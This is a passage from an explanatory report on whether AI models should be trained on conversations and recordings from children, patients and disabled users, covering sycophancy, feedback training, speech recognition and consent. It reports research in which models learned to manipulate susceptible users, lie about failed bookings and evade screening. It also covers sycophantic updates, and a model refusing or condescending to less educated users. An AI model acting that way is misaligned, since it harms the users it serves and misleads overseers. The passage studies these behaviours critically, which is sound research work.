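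The evidence on language models is mixed. Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, found that fine-tuning with differential privacy can make models worse at telling positive from negative examples that concern protected groups. The size of the effect depended on both the data and the strength of the privacy protection.

Tenorio and colleagues gave models pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expressed a stereotype, about disability or age for example. VaultGemma preferred the stereotype in 58% of pairs, compared with 63% and 64% for two ordinary Gemma models. This advantage didn't carry over consistently to the text the models wrote. On multiple-choice questions, VaultGemma did no better than chance, so its answers provided almost no evidence of how biased it was.

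A model can be less likely to stereotype disabled people and still give them worse answers. None of these experiments measured how well a privately trained chatbot answers questions from children or disabled people, so it is still unknown how much, if at all, this protection worsens the answers a user like Ellie gets.

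## Experiments on training from vulnerable users' reactions

Even if a model never repeats anything from Ellie's chat, it could learn from her thumbs-up to leave out warnings when talking to other children.

### How approval becomes a training goal

In reinforcement learning, developers train a chatbot to write replies that a reward model scores highly. If the scores reflect users' approval, training favours whatever pleases users, which could be a clear explanation or false reassurance.

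Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far this can shift a model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the ideal case,

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose 10% of a model's replies tell Ellie that skipping one infusion is fine, and these replies score one point higher than those that warn her. With β = 1, training raises their share to 23%, and with β = 3, to 69%. A developer who has the model write four replies and keeps the highest-scoring one would get false reassurance 34% of the time.

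The shift is much smaller if the model hardly ever gives false reassurance before training. But it can happen even when warnings score higher on average, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Under strong training, a few flattering replies with very high scores can outweigh many warnings with good scores.

In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, reward models scored agreement with a user's false belief above correction on a fair number of prompts, and this predicted which way the trained model would shift. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. To apply this penalty to Ellie's chat, a developer would have to know that her belief about the infusion is false, which they can't learn from her rating.

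The damage is harder to notice if only a few people reward flattery. Suppose every user rates an honest answer 0.6, while 2% of users rate harmful flattery 0.9 and the rest rate it 0.5.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Answers everyone honestly | 0.600 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.508 |
| Flatters only the 2% | 0.606 |

A model scores highest by being honest if it can't tell these users apart, and by flattering the 2% if it can. Flattering them raises the average score by only 0.006, which a developer would probably read as noise or a slight improvement. But training adjusts the model on individual conversations, and in a conversation with one of the 2%, flattery raises the score by 0.3.

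### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would lead a model to this strategy in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Language models wrote about 128,000 opening situations, played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to write more like it had in the best-rated conversations and less like it had in the worst-rated ones.

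At first, they assumed that all users gave ratings that rewarded harmful behaviour.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the fault | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
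| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights.

Few people in therapy would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal, so the researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible. The rest were "gameable", meaning that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and gave it high ratings when it supported their harmful wishes. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice. This effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

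The model could read a short profile of each user, including character traits. In one demonstration, it gave opposite kinds of advice to two nearly identical users whose traits differed. The result still held when the researchers removed information describing users as gullible. A real chatbot with a memory of past chats might find similar cues in what a lonely or frightened person has told it.

The remedies worked less well than the researchers expected. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of it, the model remained harmful in the therapy setting, though it did better on safety tests.

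The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, screen out harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions: a general question about harm, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently the best. In the booking setting, screening stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to steer people away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

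Screening failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy chats, it removed most of the openly harmful examples, but borderline ones passed, and the model still learned from them to encourage harm. In the booking and risky-advice settings, the screening model often failed to detect the manipulation.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the problem. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original, presumably because nothing in the tests resembled a gameable user. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

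Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and wrote the susceptibility into them, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can do but not how many real people would give them. They call the risky-advice setting unrealistic. When they trained on conversations of up to ten turns, harmful behaviour didn't increase much further, which they attribute to unstable training.

They also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid grader who will score its reply, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. Ellie, by contrast, has just been talking to the model when she gives it a thumbs-up.

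### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

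Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and later promised to let behaviour problems block a release even if the ratings are good.

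The episode involved a real product with 500 million weekly users, not a controlled experiment on vulnerable people, and OpenAI reported no separate results for children, patients or people in crisis. Unlike in the simulated therapy chats, the model became noticeably more flattering in general, which is probably why OpenAI caught the problem within days. Flattery aimed only at a small group could have lasted much longer.

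### Hearts, thumbs and continued use

In the clearest published experiment on real users' reactions, Meta trained its Meta AI assistant partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Meta chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant a week or two later.

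About 0.1% of replies received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the assistant, giving each at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
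| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The same training lowered the assistant's helpfulness score by 16% and also lowered its safety score. The reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

Training on hearts made the assistant more cheerful, and it said goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still writing. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the original. That could matter to someone in distress, who may mention the real problem only when asked.

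Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Lonely or distressed people may be overrepresented in these conversations, but Han and colleagues didn't break down the results by age or vulnerability.

Another Meta team found similar problems with thumbs-up ratings on its character chatbots. Nie and colleagues report that users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and instead wait for the final answer, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups would give long answers instead of asking questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up as they leave, when replies are full of thanks and compliments. Partly for these reasons, the team didn't make predicted thumbs-ups a direct training goal.

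Its main reward came from trained annotators instead, but they ranked the most engaging replies highest. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, and one raised the measure of how much people used the chatbots by 19.4%. Such a measure doesn't distinguish enjoyment from dependence, so a patient who messages a character all night during a crisis would count as a success.

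Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. Many users would welcome both changes, but a 12-year-old may find a necessary warning preachy, and the team doesn't report whether such warnings became rarer.

### What people approve of

Several studies of real people suggest that the preference for flattery extends beyond especially gullible people. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, and they placed more trust in the sycophantic model.

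In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A rating that mixes these two judgements could reward a chatbot for making people feel understood even when its advice is no better.

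More flattery doesn't always lead to higher ratings, though. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. The objective version got the lowest ratings for respect, but the ordinary one had the highest average scores for satisfaction and trust. People exchanged about the same number of messages with all four, so in these short discussions, how long they kept chatting was little help in telling which style they liked.

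Anthropic has looked for the same pattern in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations without people reading them. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as several crises at once or suicidal thoughts.

The researchers also looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, all three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

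Ratings were lower when people noticed the harm. Users who said they regretted sending a message Claude had written for them gave fewer thumbs-up than average, while users who had come to believe something false gave more than average. A developer can't rely on people who still hold a false belief to give a low rating to the conversation that led to it.

These findings are correlations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate chats may also differ from those who don't, and the software sometimes misclassified conversations.

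The team also ran a small experiment, writing 360 prompts designed to draw out such replies and generating up to 32 answers to each. It then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. This didn't make the worrying replies much more or less common. The broader training goal therefore avoided most of the bias in raw thumbs-up ratings, but it didn't improve the model's behaviour.

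Repeated agreement may be most dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. Sharma and colleagues found that, in conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude endorsed what users already believed more often than it invented falsehoods, and the problem usually grew as the conversation went on. Some users believed they were prophets or targets of a conspiracy, and Claude told them this was confirmed.

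*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chats from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. In every case, the chatbot professed love or close friendship and misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. Because the study included only people who reported harm, it can't show how common delusional spirals are or whether training on ratings caused them.

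*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who updates their beliefs after each reply, and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still lead them into a false belief. Limiting the chatbot to true statements didn't eliminate the problem, because it could still choose the truths that suited the user. Warning the user about sycophancy didn't eliminate it either. The argument is mathematical, but it suggests that vulnerability depends partly on the situation and not only on the person.

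### Learning from what went wrong

All of this counts against training for approval, but a developer can still use Ellie's chat and ignore her thumbs-up. Her complaint that the first reply was "too long and a bit scary" is useful information about how to write for a child. An expert could keep the warning but make it shorter and calmer.

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) turns complaints into rules in a similar way. A model reads the user's follow-up messages, extracts instructions for a better answer, and revises the original reply. If the user is satisfied but suggests nothing specific, the list of rules can stay empty, so the system would learn nothing from Ellie's thumbs-up. Her complaint might become "use short sentences and a gentle tone", which would still allow a warning. But if she had asked the chatbot to stop going on about the risks, the system might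 well have turned that into a rule too.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a related method that learns directly from the user's next message. If someone asks for an email and then for the answer to 27 × 4, the second message has no information about the email, so the method gives it almost no weight.

The evidence that such methods improve models is mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used real chat logs to test whether it helps to train a model on what users complained about, as well as on whether they were pleased. Adding the content of the complaints improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

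The best example from a real product comes from Meta, whose logs showed its character chatbots answering in English when people wrote in Hindi. Nie and colleagues collected these failures, trained the model on corrected examples, and fixed a bias towards English in the reward model. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. The developers already knew what a correct answer looked like, so they didn't need users' ratings to identify one.

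Something similar might work for a blind user who keeps asking for a better description of a photograph. It's harder with a patient in crisis, because someone has to decide what a good reply would have been. Sharma and colleagues argue that immediate safety should come before a user's independence in a crisis. Software like theirs could find these conversations, and clinicians could decide what a good reply should include.

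Experts can miss things too. In the booking experiment, the simulated user couldn't see that the tool had failed, and a grader who saw only the conversation would have missed it as well. The expert needs to know what happened, and for a question like Ellie's, may need to know what treatment she is having.

### Tests on real children and patients

None of these experiments trained a chatbot on real logs from children or patients and then measured the effect on them and on everyone else. Williams and colleagues could compare susceptible users with others because they had invented both groups. The Meta teams trained on data from real users but didn't report results for vulnerable ones. The experiments on hospital records and doctor-patient conversations described earlier trained on real patients' data but measured diagnoses, summaries and privacy, not how a chatbot treats its users.

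A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on these users' logs, with experts judging the models' answers to each group separately. It would also need to vary whether the logs included the users' ratings, since training on the questions might improve a model while training on the ratings made it worse.

An ordinary product test would be far too small to detect this. Suppose one in 300 prompts in Meta's heart experiment came from a severely vulnerable user, the same rate as in Anthropic's conversations. A million prompts would include about 3,300 from these users, who would give about three hearts at the usual rate. If training raised that to four, nobody could distinguish the change from chance.

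## Measurements of what exclusion costs and inclusion gains

Microsoft tells Copilot users that a model trained on more varied conversations will serve people better. The clearest test of this claim is in speech recognition, where a transcript is either right or wrong and researchers can score the same recogniser before and after training it on a group's speech.

They usually report the word error rate:

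word error rate = (words replaced + words dropped + words added) ÷ words the person said

The rate can exceed 100%. In *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz describe a recogniser that turned a child's "firetruck" into "why do not you wear". It replaced one word and added four, which gives a rate of 500%.

A transcript with a lower word error rate isn't always more useful to the speaker. In *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) compare two transcriptions of "how do you spell exercise". "How do you feel exercise" has an error rate of 20% and "how to spell exercise" has 40%, but only the second would get the speaker a useful answer.

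### Children's speech

OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio, presumably mostly of adults. In *Kid-Whisper*, Attia, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained it further on My Science Tutor, 393 hours of conversations between 1,371 primary-school pupils and a virtual science tutor. Before this further training, Whisper made three to five times as many errors on the pupils' speech as on audiobooks read by adults.

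Only about half of the recordings had transcripts, and some of those transcripts belonged to a different recording. After discarding the bad transcripts, the researchers had roughly 130 hours for training.

| Version of Whisper | Children's error rate, before and after | Adults' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Small, English only | 13.93% → 9.11% | 3.05% → 4.18% |
| Medium, English only | 13.23% → 8.91% | 3.02% → 3.95% |
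| Medium, multilingual | 12.90% → 8.61% | 2.76% → 5.32% |

In Attia and colleagues' results, the training cut errors on children by about a third. Errors on adults rose in all three versions and nearly doubled in the multilingual one, although Attia and colleagues write that the training didn't harm accuracy on adults.

A model that trains on only one kind of speech can get worse at others, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *SSVD-O* (Wang, Watanabe and Van hamme, 2026) reduces it by restricting how training can change the model. Ordinary training on Dutch and Flemish raised a small multilingual recogniser's average error rate on six other languages by 78 percentage points. The restricted method raised it by 18 points and kept about three-quarters of the improvement in Dutch and Flemish. It also helped a recogniser trained on My Science Tutor keep its accuracy on adults'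 speech.

Training on some children can also make a recogniser worse for others. After training on My Science Tutor, the medium English version's error rate on children reading from scripts rose from 18.6% to 47.9%. Adding 35 hours of scripted reading to the training data lowered it to 2.4%, but the children all read from the same 319 scripts, so the training data probably included many of the test sentences.

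The results may also leave out the children who most need help. To filter out bad transcripts, the researchers removed every recording, including test recordings, on which a large version of Whisper got more than half the words wrong. Either a wrong transcript or a child's speech that Whisper can't recognize would produce that many errors.

Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues (2026), in *KIRA*, found a similar gain with a newer recogniser, Nvidia's Parakeet. Its error rate on My Science Tutor fell from 13.88% to 8.84%. They divided the recordings differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. A version of Parakeet with about half as many weights reached 8.95%. They take this as a sign that the amount of data, not the size of the model, limits accuracy.

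A competition that ended in April 2026 tested what more data could do. Its organisers assembled more than 515 hours of children's speech with transcripts made by hand. The winners made less than half as many errors as Whisper or KidWhisper, a public model already trained on children's speech. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* gives the error rates by age for the word model it built from the winning entries:

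| Age | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31% |
| 5–7 | 11% |
| 8–11 | 10% |
| 12 and over | 5% |

If Ellie spoke her question aloud, this model would probably transcribe nearly all of it correctly, but it would get almost a third of a four-year-old's words wrong. The best entries cost an estimated $50 to $250 to train, so computing power isn't the obstacle. Flasterstein and colleagues think the most direct way to improve the models is to collect or transcribe more speech from the children they still transcribe poorly, such as younger children and those in noisy classrooms.

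Speech recognition is also less accurate for younger children in Bambara, a language spoken in Mali. In *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026), training on recordings of children reading cut the error rate for under-10s from 56% to 29%, still well above the rate for older readers. When the team tried its reading app in schools in Bamako, all the readers were 10 or older, so the trial could not show where the app failed for younger children, whose speech it recognized least accurately.

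### Adding a little disordered speech

Conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke can make speech hard to recognise. In dysarthria, the brain has trouble controlling the muscles used for speech. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites error rates that often exceed 30% for people with moderate dysarthria and 60% for those with severe dysarthria. *Evaluating Speech to Text for Children with Speech Impairment* found that three widely used recognisers made substantial errors on these children's speech.

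In Google's Project Euphonia, people with speech impairments record themselves saying phrases shown on a screen. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (Jiang, Tobin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project had 1.2 million recordings by 2024, and that people had reviewed the transcripts of 350,000 of them.

In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) trained one of Google's general speech recognisers on 1,158 hours of disordered speech from 1,246 people, mixed with about 100,000 hours of other transcribed speech. They tested it on speech from 199 other people with speech impairments, none of whose phrases appeared in the Euphonia training data.

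| Test speakers | Error rate without Euphonia speech | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild impairment | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| Moderate impairment | 29.5% | 19.6% |
| Severe impairment | 48.1% | 31.3% |
| Typical speakers, US English | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Typical speakers, 18 other languages | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Typical speakers, audiobooks | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Adding speech from new speakers, which made up about 1% of the training data, cut errors for people with impairments by about a third without reducing accuracy for typical speakers. This is better evidence for inclusion than the Whisper experiment, probably because training also continued on everyone else's speech.

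The balance of training data still matters. When the researchers drew on the Euphonia recordings 100 times as heavily in training, the error rate for people with mild impairments rose to 15.1%, worse than with no Euphonia speech. Recognition also became slightly less accurate for typical speakers.

Other people's recordings don't fully replace a person's own. On a smaller set of test recordings, adding the Euphonia speech cut the general recogniser's error rate from 28.8% to 17.5%. An older and much smaller model, tuned to each speaker, had an error rate of 11.3%. But Tobin and colleagues point out that recording enough speech for a personal model can be hard for someone whose condition affects their reading, movement, thinking or stamina.

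*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) adds that word error rate alone can't show whether a recogniser is useful to someone with a speech disorder. A recogniser that makes too many errors for dictating a long email may still work well for someone who mainly wants to switch on a lamp.

### The Speech Accessibility Project

Google can't publish the Euphonia recordings because of the terms participants agreed to. The Speech Accessibility Project collects recordings that approved researchers and companies can use. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign runs it with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. About 2,000 people had contributed by the end of September 2025. The project's *Conduct research through the project* describes a data package with 1,090 hours of recordings from about 1,130 people.

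The project ran its first competition in 2025, using 415 hours of recordings from 524 people. The best entry had a word error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for Whisper without extra training. Not all of that improvement came from the new data, because the winning team started with Parakeet instead of Whisper. Ten of the 22 teams failed to beat Whisper without extra training, so having the right recordings doesn't guarantee a better recogniser.

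People with ALS, a form of motor neurone disease, gained more than people with Parkinson's disease, who supplied 73% of the training speech because the project had recruited them first. Whisper's error rate was about 17% for both groups, while the top five entries averaged 7.4% for ALS and 10.1% for Parkinson's. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the test speakers with ALS may have varied less. There were too few test speakers with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke for separate results.

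The second competition, in 2026, used a larger and more balanced collection. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, trained Parakeet on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. On the first hidden test, their best entry got 7.81% of characters wrong, compared with 15.26% for the official baseline.

They also compared a simpler version of their model with the original Parakeet on speech from 124 people it hadn't been trained on, grouping the people by how badly Whisper transcribed them. The table covers only sentences that weren't in the training data.

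| Errors by Whisper | Parakeet before training | Parakeet after training | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.38% | 1.91% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 5.57% | 4.04% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 17.00% | 10.89% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 51.88% | 30.62% | 41% |

The people whose speech Whisper transcribed least accurately gained the most from training, but the trained model still got nearly a third of their characters wrong. Nguyen and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the remaining error rates are low enough for practical use. When the test also included sentences from the training data, the error rate for these same speakers was only 16.38%, which understates the model's errors on new sentences by almost half.

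Neither competition tested typical speakers, so these results can't rule out a loss for them. Tobin and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on that point.

### How an average hides a group

Suppose 99% of the speech a recogniser hears has a 5% error rate, and the other 1% comes from people with an error rate of 50%. The average is

0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 50% = 5.45%

Halving the second group's errors would make the product much better for them but would lower the average by only 0.25 points, to 5.20%. The developer could get the same result by reducing everyone else's error rate from 5% to 4.75%, which hardly anyone would notice. A team that judges its work by the average therefore has little reason to spend months improving the product for the 1%.

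A standard test can completely fail to show how well a recogniser works for a group if no one from that group is in the test. In Tobin and colleagues' experiment, the audiobook score was 2.4% whether the error rate for people with severe impairments was 48% or 31%. Averages can mask harm as well as improvement. Nguyen and colleagues tried several changes that made no difference overall but made the recogniser worse for slow or severely affected speakers.

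### Chatbots that know the answer but don't give it

A chatbot's answer is harder to score than a transcript, and a gap in scores between groups doesn't show what caused it. The model may have learned too little about the lower-scoring group, or it may have learned the right information but refuse to give it, misjudge who is asking, or rely on a stereotype.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, asked three models the same multiple-choice questions, with a short biography of an invented user before each one. These are the results for Claude Opus on 1,000 science questions in one of their experiments:

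| Described user | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No description | 95.6% |
| Highly educated American | 94.1% |
| Less educated American | 91.7% |
| Highly educated Iranian | 94.8% |
| Less educated Iranian | 69.3% |

Claude clearly could have given most of the answers it failed to give. It correctly answered a question about nuclear bombs when the prompt included no user biography, but when the biography described a less educated Russian, it said it wasn't comfortable discussing weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. Across both sets of questions, it refused 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

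Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that people's ratings contributed to this, because raters who don't know a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. They also suspect that training taught the model to withhold answers that might mislead someone. More physics in the training data wouldn't fix the problem, and if they are right, more ratings from the same users could make it worse.

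The problem also varied between models. With the same biographies, GPT-4's science score stayed within one point of its usual level. The much smaller Llama 3 dropped from 89% to 67% even for the highly educated American, so the extra text may have lowered its score whoever the user was. The researchers acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures. The experiment shows that a model can treat people this way, but the companies have since replaced all three models, so it doesn't show whether current ones do.

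Tests of how models respond to children suggest a similar cause. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) tested leading models on conversations with children and teenagers and found serious safety failures. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote realistic questions for ages 7 to 11 and varied what the model knew about the child. Another language model scored the answers using criteria from developmental psychology.

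Scores were 8.6% to 46.8% higher when the question hinted that a child was asking than when it gave no clue. Stating the child's age raised scores by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. The models could therefore already answer children better than they did by default. In Ellie's case, the school play hints that she is a child, but she uses her mother's account, which suggests that the user is 41. Telling the chatbot her age might help her more than training it on her chats, and would reveal much less about her.

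Knowing the user's age doesn't solve every problem. In longer simulated conversations, answer quality fell by as much as 0.959 points on a five-point scale. Simulated children may also be easier to understand than real ones, who can change the subject mid-sentence.

Disclosing a disability can make a model's answers worse. *AccessEval* (2025) compared ordinary questions with versions that mentioned a disability. Answer quality dropped by about 37% when the question mentioned a visual impairment and by more than 42% when it mentioned a mobility impairment. Some answers recommended tools meant for a different disability, which looks like missing knowledge. Others relied on outdated assumptions, which a model could learn from data that mentions disabled people often but describes them badly.

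The same study found that answers about hearing impairments had a more negative tone. This is weaker evidence of bias, since an accurate answer about a difficulty may use more negative words than one about a holiday.

People in the same group may want different things. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), autistic people compared the advice models gave with and without a mention of autism. Some found the autism-specific advice stereotyped, and one noticed that the models praised other users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in. Others liked it for being more direct and giving them specific things to do, and one called the ordinary answers "word vomit". A developer could include plenty of autistic people's chats and still train a model to give all of them the advice most of them preferred.

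A better interface can help people who use communication aids even when none of their logs go into training. Google's SpeakFaster, which Cai and colleagues described in 2024, expands a few typed initials into a full sentence using language models trained on public dialogues. Two people with ALS who typed with their eyes wrote 29% to 60% faster with it. Two people are far too few to show how well it would work for others, but they can judge their typing speed for themselves.

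The case for including conversations may be strongest for patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 British adults invented medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever method they normally would. The models' medical knowledge often didn't reach users, partly because users left out important details. Real conversations with patients could help a model learn what to ask, although developers could also learn this from volunteers in such an experiment.

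The better diagnoses in the Yale experiment showed that patients' records can also add medical knowledge. None of the chatbot tests made a similar comparison before and after adding a group's conversations.

### Children in drug trials

Medicine has a longer history of excluding children to protect them. For much of the twentieth century, drug companies tested most medicines only on adults. Doctors therefore prescribed these medicines to children off-label, meaning for an age group or use that regulators hadn't approved. They often estimated the dose from the child's weight.

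Estimates of how medicines would affect children could be badly wrong. In the 1950s, newborns died after doctors gave them the antibiotic chloramphenicol, because their livers were too immature to break it down. In a survey of children's wards in five European countries, published in 2000, 67% of the 624 children received at least one unlicensed or off-label medicine.

A 1997 US law offered companies six more months of protection from competitors if they studied a medicine in children. A 2003 law required such studies for many new medicines, and the European Union introduced both a requirement and a reward in 2007. These studies have added information about children to roughly a thousand US drug labels. Some showed that the usual estimates of children's doses were too low. For example, children under five needed a higher dose of the epilepsy drug gabapentin, relative to their weight, than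 older children did.

Similarly, excluding children's chats from training data doesn't stop children from using chatbots. Ellie can still ask one about her infusion, and it may answer her as it would an adult.

But a trial limits what happens to a child in ways that chat logs don't. An ethics committee approves the plan, and researchers enrol a set number of children for a set time. Doctors watch for harm and can stop the trial early. Researchers also measure what happened to each child. Ellie's log contains whatever she typed, including details about the play and her teacher's name, but it doesn't record whether she went to her infusion. A developer may reuse it for purposes nobody had thought of when she typed it.

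The laws also required paediatric trials, which measure how a finished medicine affects children. The closest equivalent for AI is a supervised test of a finished chatbot with children, which is different from collecting training data. Medicine's experience is a good argument for requiring such tests, but a much weaker one for collecting every child's conversations. The laws obliged companies to run the trials, and families could still refuse to take part.

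### Volunteers' recordings and ordinary logs

The case for including these users is strong for speech recognition. Recognisers improved for children and for people with various conditions, and Tobin and colleagues showed that this needn't reduce accuracy for anyone else. Developers also hold ordinary voice recordings, such as the children's Alexa recordings that Amazon retained, but the largest gains for disordered speech came from people who had made recordings for the purpose.

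Those recordings come with the right transcript, because the volunteer reads a phrase from a screen. With an ordinary voice log, someone has to work out what the person said. Tobin and colleagues used speech-language pathologists to transcribe free conversation. If a developer did the same with users' logs, more people would listen to them. If it used the recogniser's own output instead, it would be training on the mistakes it wanted to correct.

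Volunteers' recordings of prompted phrases also improved recognition of unprompted speech. Adding these recordings, from Euphonia, to the training data cut errors by 26% in the conversations of 29 people with speech impairments, compared with 33% on prompted phrases, so most of the benefit carried over to everyday speech.

My Science Tutor is the closest of these collections to an ordinary conversation log, because the children talked to a tutoring program in their own words. It shows that such conversations can be valuable. But the children discussed magnets and circuits in a structured lesson, not their health at home, and even these recordings needed a lot of cleaning before they were useful.

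The best argument for ordinary logs is that volunteers don't represent everyone. The Euphonia training data included only 18 people with profound speech impairments, and the test included none. Someone who tires after three sentences may never volunteer to record 300, though they may speak to a phone every day. Privacy laws can exclude people too. The Speech Accessibility Project said it couldn't recruit in Illinois, Texas or Washington because of state laws, so the University of Illinois couldn't record people in its own state.

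Logs might not fill these gaps, because people are likely to stop using a voice assistant that never understands them. Those with the highest error rates may therefore leave the fewest recordings. Recruiting them directly, with shorter sessions or help from a carer, could reach people both methods now miss.

The case for training chatbots on these users' ordinary conversations is much weaker. The tests found gaps, but several of the models already had the knowledge they needed. A developer could first tell the model that it is talking to a child, correct unjustified refusals, and test the answers with volunteers. Ellie's log might still show something new, such as how a 12-year-old raises the idea of skipping a treatment. To show that such logs are needed, the developer would have to compare a model trained on them with one that already had these improvements.

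## Rules on consent and on when data counts as anonymous

Privacy law lets a developer train on chats like Ellie's without asking anyone if the chats no longer concern an identifiable person. Otherwise the developer needs a legal ground. That may mean getting consent, which a 12-year-old usually can't give herself.

### The American list and the American expert

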